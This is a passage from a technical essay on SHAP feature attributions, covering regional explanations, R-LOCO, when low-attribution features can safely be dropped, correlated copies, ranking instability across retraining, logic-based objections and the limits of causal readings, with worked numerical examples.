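Clustering doesn't necessarily prevent cancellation either. The best division of the four cases into two clusters separates the cases with x1 = 1 from those with x1 = 0, and the average attribution for x2 is zero in both clusters.

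#### Changing the background as well

Regional explanations take both the explained sample and the background data from the group. If the two cases with x1 = 1 supply both, the base value is 17 and the model in this region is 14 + 6·x2. The attributions of x2 are 3 and −3, and x1 gets zero. In the other region the output is always 10, so both features get zero. These results match the formula, in which x2 has an effect only when x1 is 1.

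The signed attributions of x2 still average to zero within each region, because the sample and the background are the same. The analyst should therefore report a curve or a mean absolute value for each region. The influence of x1 now appears in the difference between the base values, 17 and 10, instead of in the attributions, so a report that omitted the base values would hide the more influential feature.

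Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, find the regions with a decision tree. At each step, the algorithm tries splits on different features and thresholds and keeps the one that brings the model closest to a sum of separate effects within each part. They test it on a model that returns x0 if x1 is at least 0 and x2 otherwise, and it splits the data at x1 = 0.02, very close to the correct threshold of 0.

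Before the split, three measures of importance disagreed strongly about x1 because the PDP-based measure ignores interactions, SHAP splits them equally among the features involved, and permutation importance gives each of those features the whole interaction. Within the two regions almost no interaction was left, so the three measures agreed. Analysts can use this as a check. If such measures disagree within a region when they use the same background, the model still has interactions there.

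Regional explanations have costs of their own:

- *The regions may not be unique.* Splitting the four cases on x2 removes the interaction just as well as splitting on x1. The report would then say that x1 adds 10 when x2 is 1 and 4 when x2 is 0. Both descriptions are correct, but they sound quite different.
- *Smaller groups give noisier averages.* The algorithm also picks the splits that look best in the data, so it is safer to find the regions on one part of the data and compute the averages on another.
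- *The computation can be heavy.* The method of Herbinger and Wright's team recomputes the SHAP values after every split. Laberge's team avoids this by comparing every instance with every other once, in advance, but the table of results grows with the square of the number of instances. For the mortality data it would have over 16 billion entries. They used samples of 600 instances instead.
- *Readers can only take in a few regions.* A tree with fifty leaves may remove nearly all the interactions, but it replaces one chart with fifty.

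An analyst who wants interventional and conditional SHAP to agree also needs regions when features are correlated. The GRANITE method of Herbinger and colleagues can search for regions where features depend less on each other, as well as regions with fewer interactions. In their example, x4 tends to be high when x3 is 1 and low when x3 is −1, so conditional SHAP gives x4 some of the credit for x3. Splitting on x3 removes this difference between the two kinds of SHAP.

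In *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, Laberge and Ahmad group the features instead of the instances. If x1 and x2 form one player, that player gets the full 6.5 in case (1,1), and there is no interaction left to divide. The analyst then learns nothing about x1 and x2 separately, which seems acceptable for neighbouring pixels but less so for income and age.

### Credit for features that the model doesn't use locally

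*Regional Explanations* argues that the problem begins before any averaging, in the attributions themselves. The paper considers a model that switches between two formulas:

f = x1 + x2 if x6 ≤ 0, and f = x3 + x4 if x6 > 0

All features are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. For an instance with x6 ≤ 0, the output depends only on x1 and x2, but x3 and x4 still get credit, for the same reason that x2 gets 0.75 in case (0,1) of the four-case example. The attribution is ¾·x1 for x1 and ¼·x3 for x3. If x1 is 0.2 and x3 is 0.8, the attributions are 0.15 and 0.20, so x3 ranks above x1 even though the output for this instance doesn't depend on x3.

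The paper's alternative is R-LOCO (regional leave-out-covariates), which works in four steps:

1. Train one model on all the features, and one more for each feature with that feature left out.
2. For each instance, record how much the error grows when each feature is missing.
3. Cluster the instances by these increases.
4. Average the increases within each cluster, and use the averages as the explanation for every instance in it.

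The paper proves that if a cluster lies entirely within one region of a piecewise linear model, the scores of features that don't define the regions depend only on the formula for that region. If some instances in the cluster come from other regions, the error grows in proportion to their share of the cluster.

In simulations, the paper measured how often each method's highest-ranked features were the ones the model used for that instance, excluding the switching feature. For the model above, R-LOCO was right 97% of the time, LIME 53% and SHAP 41%. The figures were 86%, 43% and 30% for a model with nonlinear terms, and 67%, 44% and 44% for one with interactions. When R-LOCO was given the true regions, it was right 94% to 100% of the time, so its mistakes come mainly from the clustering.

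The 41% for SHAP is hard to explain. The exact attributions are ¾ of the feature's value for used features and ¼ for unused ones. Picking the two largest should therefore find the right features about 80% of the time, and picking two of the five candidates at random would give 40%. Either the scoring differs from the paper's description or something went wrong in the computation. The argument about unused features doesn't depend on this number, but the experiment probably exaggerates how often those features mislead anyone.

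The paper also tested the methods on two real datasets, by setting each method's highest-ranked features to zero and measuring how much the model's error changed. On diabetes data, R-LOCO did best throughout. On Californian house prices, it did best for the top three features, and the regional trees of Laberge's team did slightly better after that. Clustering SHAP values and averaging within the clusters did no better than plain SHAP values. The test somewhat favours R-LOCO, because both measure changes in error, while SHAP explains the model's output.

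R-LOCO also has limitations. If the model returns x2 when x1 is positive and −x2 when it is negative, leaving out either feature increases the squared error by the same amount in both regions, so the clustering can't separate the two regions. The paper suggests fixing this by adding signed differences to the clustering. Like feature ablation, R-LOCO gives two identical features scores of zero. Its scores also have no direction and don't add up to the prediction. On the house-price data, R-LOCO took 34 seconds in total, compared with 21 for SHAP, although it needed only 0.03 seconds to explain the instances after training.

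A defender of SHAP can reply that the credit for x3 is correct when the comparison is with the whole population, where x6 isn't always negative and x3 matters for half of the people. On this view, an analyst who wants to assume x6 ≤ 0 should choose a background where that holds. Then x1 and x2 get their full values, x3 and x4 get zero, and the sum rule still holds. This reply seems right, but the analyst has to know where the regions are, and finding them is the difficult part for both methods.

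The choice of statistic also matters when averaging. Over all instances with x6 ≤ 0, the signed average SHAP values of x1 and x3 are both zero because positive and negative values cancel. With the whole population as background, mean absolute SHAP is 0.375 for x1 and 0.125 for x3. With only the region's instances as background, it is 0.5 for x1 and zero for x3.

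## Deciding whether a feature with a small average can be dropped

Researchers often use mean absolute SHAP values to shorten a list of features. For example, they picked the top 4 of 32 features for a closer look in a study of wastewater treatment, and the top 20 of 48 measurements in a study of ageing. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) list ten such uses in recent scientific papers and ask whether it is safe to ignore the lowest-ranked features.

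The answer depends on what "safe" means. An analyst might be asking any of these:

- Does the fitted model use the feature?
- Would a model retrained without the feature predict worse?
- Would changing the feature change the outcome in the world?

A weather model can use a barometer reading, and the reading helps it predict rain, but moving the barometer's needle doesn't cause rain.

### Zero attributions for a feature the model needs

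Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that a model's output on a dataset can depend on a feature even when that feature's interventional SHAP value is exactly zero for every instance in the dataset. In their example, the values of two features lie on a ring, and the output depends on both, yet one feature's SHAP value is zero everywhere on the ring.

A ring of just four points is enough to show how this happens. Suppose the data are (1,0), (−1,0), (0,1) and (0,−1), all equally common, and the model is

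f = x1·(1 − 4·x2²)

The model returns x1 if x2 is 0, and −3·x1 if x2 is 1 or −1. At all four points, x1 is 0 whenever x2 is nonzero, so the output equals x1. The base value is 0.

At the point (1,0), the output is 1. If only x1 is known, the analyst draws x2 from the data. Half of the draws give an output of 1 and half give −3, so the expected output is −1. If only x2 is known, the expected output is 0. Adding x1 first therefore lowers the expected output from 0 to −1, and adding it second raises the expected output from 0 to 1. These changes average to a SHAP value of 0 for x1, which leaves x2 with a SHAP value of 1. The same happens at (−1,0) with the signs reversed, and both SHAP values are 0 at the other two points. Mean absolute SHAP is 0 for x1 and 0.5 for x2, even though the output equals x1 at every data point.

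The problem comes from the −3, which the model returns only for combinations such as (1,1). These combinations never occur in the data, but interventional SHAP creates them when it fills in unknown features. The model could return any value for them without changing its predictions on real data.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found their examples with an optimization program that searched for outputs that would hide a feature. A trained model is unlikely to produce such outputs by chance, so exact zeros of this kind are probably rare. But training does little to control a model's outputs on combinations absent from the training data, so milder distortions could be common. Other researchers have exploited this weakness to make an unfair model look fair.

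### What a zero does guarantee

Bhattacharjee and colleagues solve the problem by looking at more points, which they call the extended support. It contains every combination formed by choosing each feature's value separately from the values it takes in the data. For the four points above, it has nine combinations. They prove that a feature's interventional SHAP value is zero at every point of the extended support exactly when the model's output never depends on that feature there. In the example, x1 has a SHAP value of −2 at (1,1), so the model uses it.

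With two features, the proof takes a few lines. If the SHAP value of x1 is zero, the Shapley formula gives

f(x1, x2) = v(nothing) + v(x2) − v(x1)

The term v(x2) depends only on x2, and v(x1) depends only on x1. If we hold x1 fixed and average both sides over x2, the left side becomes v(x1), by definition, and the right side becomes a constant minus v(x1). So v(x1) is half of that constant for every x1, and f depends only on x2. The averaging step uses combinations of x1 and x2 that may not occur in the data, so zero attributions on the data alone aren't enough.

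For more features, the proof writes the SHAP value of feature i as A − B, where A is a weighted average of v(S ∪ {i}) over the subsets S without i, and B is the same average of v(S). B can't depend on feature i, so if A − B is zero, A can't either. The proof still has to show that f doesn't depend on i. This follows because the step from f to A never turns a nonzero function into zero, since A includes f with a weight of 1/d, where d is the number of features. Making this rigorous for correlated features takes some Lie theory (the algebra of operations whose order matters).

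#### Small averages instead of zeros

Real averages are seldom exactly zero, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues also prove a bound. It requires computing the attributions on data in which each feature keeps its own distribution but is independent of the others. If the outputs lie between 0 and 1 and the feature's mean absolute SHAP is at most ε, then some function that ignores the feature has a mean squared difference from f of less than

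d² · ε

With ten features and ε = 0.0001, the bound is 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.1. With ε = 0.01, the bound is 1, which is useless for outputs between 0 and 1.

The root mean square gives a much better bound. An interaction among k independent features enters a feature's mean squared SHAP with weight 1/k², as shown earlier, but dropping the feature loses the whole interaction. The typical error from dropping it is therefore at most its root mean square SHAP times the largest number of features that interact. If every attribution of a feature has size 0.01 in a model with ten features, the typical error is at most 0.1. If the model is a sum of trees with at most three splits on any path, at most three features interact, and the bound falls to 0.03.

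A similar bound holds for KernelSHAP, with ε replaced by ε + η, where η measures how far the computed average is from the value that KernelSHAP approaches with more data. The proof works even if KernelSHAP's results are not close to the true SHAP values.

#### Shuffling the columns

The remedy is to shuffle each column of the data table separately, then use the shuffled table as both the sample being explained and the background data. This requires no changes to the SHAP software. In the four-point example, it raises the expected mean absolute SHAP of x1 from 0 to 0.5, the same as for x2.

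The drawback is that the average now includes unrealistic inputs, such as husbands who have never married. A feature can get a long bar merely because the model uses it on such rows, so the method will sometimes keep a feature that no real prediction needs. The error bound also applies to the shuffled rows. Suppose two features always agree and have 100 equally common values. Then only 1% of the shuffled rows are realistic, and a mean squared error of 0.001 over all the shuffled rows could be as high as 0.1 over the realistic ones. It seems best to use the shuffled table for deciding what to drop and the original table for describing the model.

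A more direct test, which doesn't use Shapley values, is to replace the feature's value in each real row with its values from other rows and check whether the prediction ever changes. If it never does, the model doesn't need the feature on these data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give advice for people who use SHAP to eliminate features, but they don't recommend it as a first choice.

### Copies and correlated features

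Suppose x2 is an exact copy of x1 and the model is f = x1. For an instance whose output is 1 above the base value, three measures give three different answers:

| Measure | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional SHAP | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional SHAP | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Change in the output after retraining without the feature | 0 | 0 |

Interventional and conditional SHAP again disagree about features that are copies of each other, and retraining shows that either feature can replace the other. Verdinelli and Wasserman use the term "correlation distortion" for the way correlation shrinks a feature's importance, and point out that it affects Shapley values as well as methods that leave out one feature at a time.

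The distortion gets worse with more copies. Suppose ten copies share an effect of size 1, and an independent feature has an effect of 0.2. Conditional SHAP gives each copy 0.1, regardless of which copies the model uses. Interventional SHAP does the same if the model weights the copies equally. All ten copies rank below the independent feature, so an analyst who drops the ten lowest-ranked features removes the largest effect in the model.

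Dropping one feature at a time, then retraining and recomputing, avoids this mistake. The remaining copies score higher after each step. When four are left, each scores 0.25, and the independent feature has the lowest score. Treating the ten copies as a single player also works, if the analyst knows that they are copies.

Real features are seldom exact copies, but a model can still use one in place of another. In *Development of a machine learning-based classification model for diabetic foot*, white blood cell count and neutrophil count both had high SHAP importance, probably because both reflect inflammation. Leaving out one feature from each correlated pair lowered the model's AUC by less than 0.02. But the correlation between the two counts was only 0.31, so other features may also have made up for the missing ones.

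Copies also change the attributions of unrelated features. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* derives the formulas for conditional SHAP. In case (1,1) of the four-case example, x1 gets 4.25 and x2 gets 2.25. If the table also contains a copy of x2, x1 gets 4.5, and x2 and its copy get 1 each, which adds up to 2, not the original 2.25. The attribution of x1 rises because x1 adds more to the output when x2 is already known, and with two copies in the random order, one of them is more likely to come before x1.

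Frye and colleagues argue that copies shouldn't always share credit equally. If one feature causes the other, an analyst may want to give the cause all the credit, which their asymmetric values allow. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* suggests that this would also leave the other features' attributions unchanged. They are unchanged if the copy always comes last, which gives 4.25, 2.25 and 0. But if the copy only has to come after x2, they change, because x2 comes before x1 in two of the three permitted orders. The values are then 4.5, 2 and 0.

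### Why a fair share is a poor guide to selection

*Shapley values for feature selection* uses a shared taxi to show that a sizeable Shapley value isn't a good reason to keep a feature. Suppose three passengers live along the same route, and their fares would be 3, 7 and 10 if they travelled alone. Sharing a taxi costs 10 in total, and the Shapley values split this reasonably into 1, 3 and 6. But if the players are features and the numbers measure accuracy, a model using only the third feature is as accurate as one using all three, yet the other two features get 40% of the credit.

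Low values can also mislead. Suppose a model scores 5 with either x2 or x3 alone and 9 with both. It scores 0 with x1 alone but 10 with x1 and either of the others, as might happen if x1 is a control measurement that corrects an error x2 and x3 share. With all three features it also scores 10. The Shapley values are 2 for x1 and 4 for each of the others. An analyst who wants two features and drops the one with the lowest value gets a score of 9, although x1 and either of the others would give 10.

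These examples apply to any Shapley value, including one based on accuracy. Mean absolute SHAP is also flawed because it doesn't use the true outcomes. *Shapley values for feature selection* reports simulations in which mean absolute SHAP ranked a redundant feature first, while SAGE did not.

A SAGE value of zero is also more informative than a small positive one. If a model predicts as well as possible, learning another feature never raises its expected loss under conditional SAGE. A value of zero therefore means that the feature adds nothing to any subset of the others, so a model retrained without it would predict just as well. A positive value doesn't show that the retrained model would do worse, because a feature can have a positive value even when an exact copy could replace it. The analyst has to retrain without the feature to find out.

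### Describing the model or describing the data

The choice between interventional and conditional SHAP depends on why the analyst wants to drop a feature, because interventional SHAP describes the model, while conditional SHAP describes the information in its predictions. One argument for interventional values is that if the model never reads a column, an engineer can remove it from a bank's computer system without changing any decision. Crediting unread columns, as conditional SHAP can, also makes the results depend on which columns the analyst counts as players. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* gives the example of a sensitive feature that is perfectly correlated with a harmless-looking one. Two fairness audits of the same model can produce different numbers only because one of them includes the harmless-looking feature.

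An interventional Shapley value of zero can hide the influence of a protected attribute that the model picks up through other features. A scientist would also regard it as an accident which of two identical features the model uses. *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (2022) compares lasso and ridge regression trained on identical features. Lasso gives all the weight to one feature and ridge divides it equally, although their predictions are the same.

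The paper proves that one score can't show both which features a model uses and which features matter in the data. Suppose a table lists height in centimetres and in inches, and two models predict perfectly, one using only the centimetres and the other only the inches. If a perfect model's scores must match the importance of the features in the data, both models must have the same scores. But each model must give zero to the column it doesn't use, so both columns must get zero in both models, and the scores can't add up to the prediction. Conditional SHAP avoids this contradiction by giving credit to unused columns, while interventional SHAP doesn't require its scores to match the data.

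Scientists who don't want to overlook any informative feature can instead use marginal contribution importance (MCI), which scores each feature by the most it adds to any subset. All ten copies in the earlier example would score 1 and rank above the independent feature. However, *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* also proves that the average of a feature's MCI scores across instances can differ from its score in the averaged game. Suppose a feature adds 2 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second in one instance, and the reverse in another. Its score is 2 in both instances, but in the averaged game it adds 1 in either position, so its score there is 1.

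An analyst who wants to delete a column without retraining needs attributions that explain the model, while one who is deciding what to measure in the next study needs attributions that explain the data.

### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

Two copies of a feature can swap places in a ranking depending on which one the model happens to read. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that a ranking of correlated features can't be faithful (reflect the model), stable (stay the same after retraining) and complete (put every pair of features in order) all at once. This is because, if two features are interchangeable, training can produce a model that relies more on one and an equally good model that relies more on the other. A ranking that is faithful to both models has to change between them, unless it declares a tie.

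Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable feature rankings in 68% of them. In the worst case, when two features are interchangeable, retraining reverses their order half the time.

They recommend training about 25 models with different random seeds, averaging each feature's mean absolute SHAP over the models, and reporting a tie when the difference between two features is too small. The number of models needed to separate two features is about

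2.71 · σ² / Δ²

where Δ is the average gap between them and σ is the standard deviation of that gap across models. If the gap is half its standard deviation, this gives 11 models.

This is good advice for anyone who wants to draw conclusions about the data. Caraker and colleagues go further and call SHAP-based audits for proxy discrimination "provably unreliable" when features are correlated. That seems too strong for an audit of a model already in use, because its random seed is fixed and the auditor wants to know what this model does rather than what models trained with other seeds would have done.

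*A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compares SHAP rankings of 47 features across all 190 pairs of random seeds. The average rank correlation between seeds was 0.76 to 0.79 for two kinds of tree ensemble. It wasn't higher mainly because the many features with almost no importance changed places. The top five were more stable. On average, the features that appeared in both top-five lists made up 76% to 80% of those that appeared in either, compared with 38% for a simple neural network.

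An analyst who drops the ten features with the lowest averages will therefore probably drop a somewhat different ten after each retraining. This does little harm if all ten are close to useless, but it can do a lot of harm if some are copies of each other.

Trying different seeds also doesn't show how much a ranking would change with new data. *Measurable Does Not Imply Transportable* (2026) audits model explanations in multi-year field trials. On its similarity measure, main effects scored higher than genotype-by-environment effects in the target years 2020 to 2024. In 2019 the order was reversed with all five seeds, so someone with data from only that year could not have learned by comparing seeds that the order would be different in later years.

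### The objection from guaranteed predictions

In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) reject Shapley values altogether as a measure of importance. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee that prediction, whatever values the other features take. In their view, an irrelevant feature should get an attribution of zero.

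In one example, a decision tree returns class 1 whenever x1 is 1. When x1 is 0, it returns class 0 unless x3 is 1, in which case it returns class 2, 5 or 8 depending on x2. For the instance (1, 2, 2), x1 alone guarantees class 1, so x2 and x3 are irrelevant. But if all combinations of feature values are equally likely, the SHAP values are 0 for x1, 0.17 for x2 and −0.5 for x3.

This example is easy to answer because class numbers are only labels, so averaging them makes no sense. If the analyst explains the probability of class 1 instead, x1 gets 0.5 and the other features get zero.

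The objection still applies, because similar conflicts occur in models with only two classes. Huang and Marques-Silva examined a published decision tree for diagnosing meningococcal disease. In 151 of 768 instances (19.7%), at least one irrelevant feature had a larger SHAP value than a relevant one. The share was about 17% for another published tree and between 11.5% and 33.3% for five decision diagrams. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) reports the same problem in regression models.

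For one patient in the meningococcal example, age and the absence of vomiting guarantee the prediction of disease. The absence of petechiae (small spots of bleeding under the skin) is therefore irrelevant to the prediction, but it gets a SHAP value of −0.14, more than three times the size of the 0.04 for vomiting. A defender of SHAP can reply that the value is correct as a comparison with the average patient. Petechiae are a strong sign of the disease in this tree, so learning that a patient has none lowers the expected output when age and vomiting are unknown. In the four-case example, x2 gets 0.75 in case (0,1) for the same reason.

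Huang and Marques-Silva respond to the objection that the two approaches measure different things by pointing out that irrelevant features also never appear in the smallest changes that would flip a prediction. This is a good argument against using SHAP values to tell people what to change, but a much weaker one against reading them as differences from an average. Huang and Marques-Silva also report that, in initial experiments, Shapley values computed from a fixed baseline had even more conflicts.

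*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) traces the conflicts to the Shapley formula's use of every subset of features, and argues that some of them shouldn't count. *Logic-Based Explainability* describes newer scores built from the minimal sets of features that guarantee a prediction.

The two sides agree on when a feature can be dropped altogether. A feature is irrelevant to the prediction for every combination of feature values exactly when the model's output never depends on it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that this is also exactly when the feature's interventional SHAP value is zero for all those combinations.

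### Important features are not necessarily causes

*Machine Learning Is Not Just for Prediction*, a review of exploratory machine learning in medicine, warns that readers often assume important features cause disease, and that authors sometimes describe them as causes without noticing. The word "interventional" may encourage this, but interventional SHAP intervenes on the model's input, not the patient.

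*Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* describes a researcher who predicts cancer from gum chewing and earaches, without data on smoking. Smoking causes cancer and also leads people to chew gum. Doctors also recommend gum for earaches, which are unrelated to cancer.

Suppose half of people smoke and half have earaches, independently. People chew gum if they smoke or have an earache, and otherwise don't. The risk of cancer is 20% for smokers and zero for everyone else. A gum chewer without an earache must be a smoker, so the model correctly predicts a risk of 20%. A gum chewer with an earache is a smoker half of the time, so the model predicts 10%. The model uses earaches and would predict less accurately if retrained without them. But giving a smoker an earache doesn't prevent cancer, and neither does taking away the gum. Smoking is the only cause, but it gets no attribution because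 it isn't in the table.

A real cause can also have a SHAP value of zero even when it is in the table. If exercise prevents a disease only by lowering weight, an accurate model may use weight but not exercise. The interventional SHAP value of exercise is then zero for everyone, even though exercise prevents the disease.

A better average wouldn't solve this, because attributions depend only on the model and the data, and different causal relations can produce the same data. If two features always agree, the data look the same whether the first causes the second, the second causes the first, or something else causes both. Sarpong and Commey note that attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers rarely state. Frye and colleagues' asymmetric values can use such assumptions, but the analyst has to supply them from an experiment or knowledge of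 the subject.
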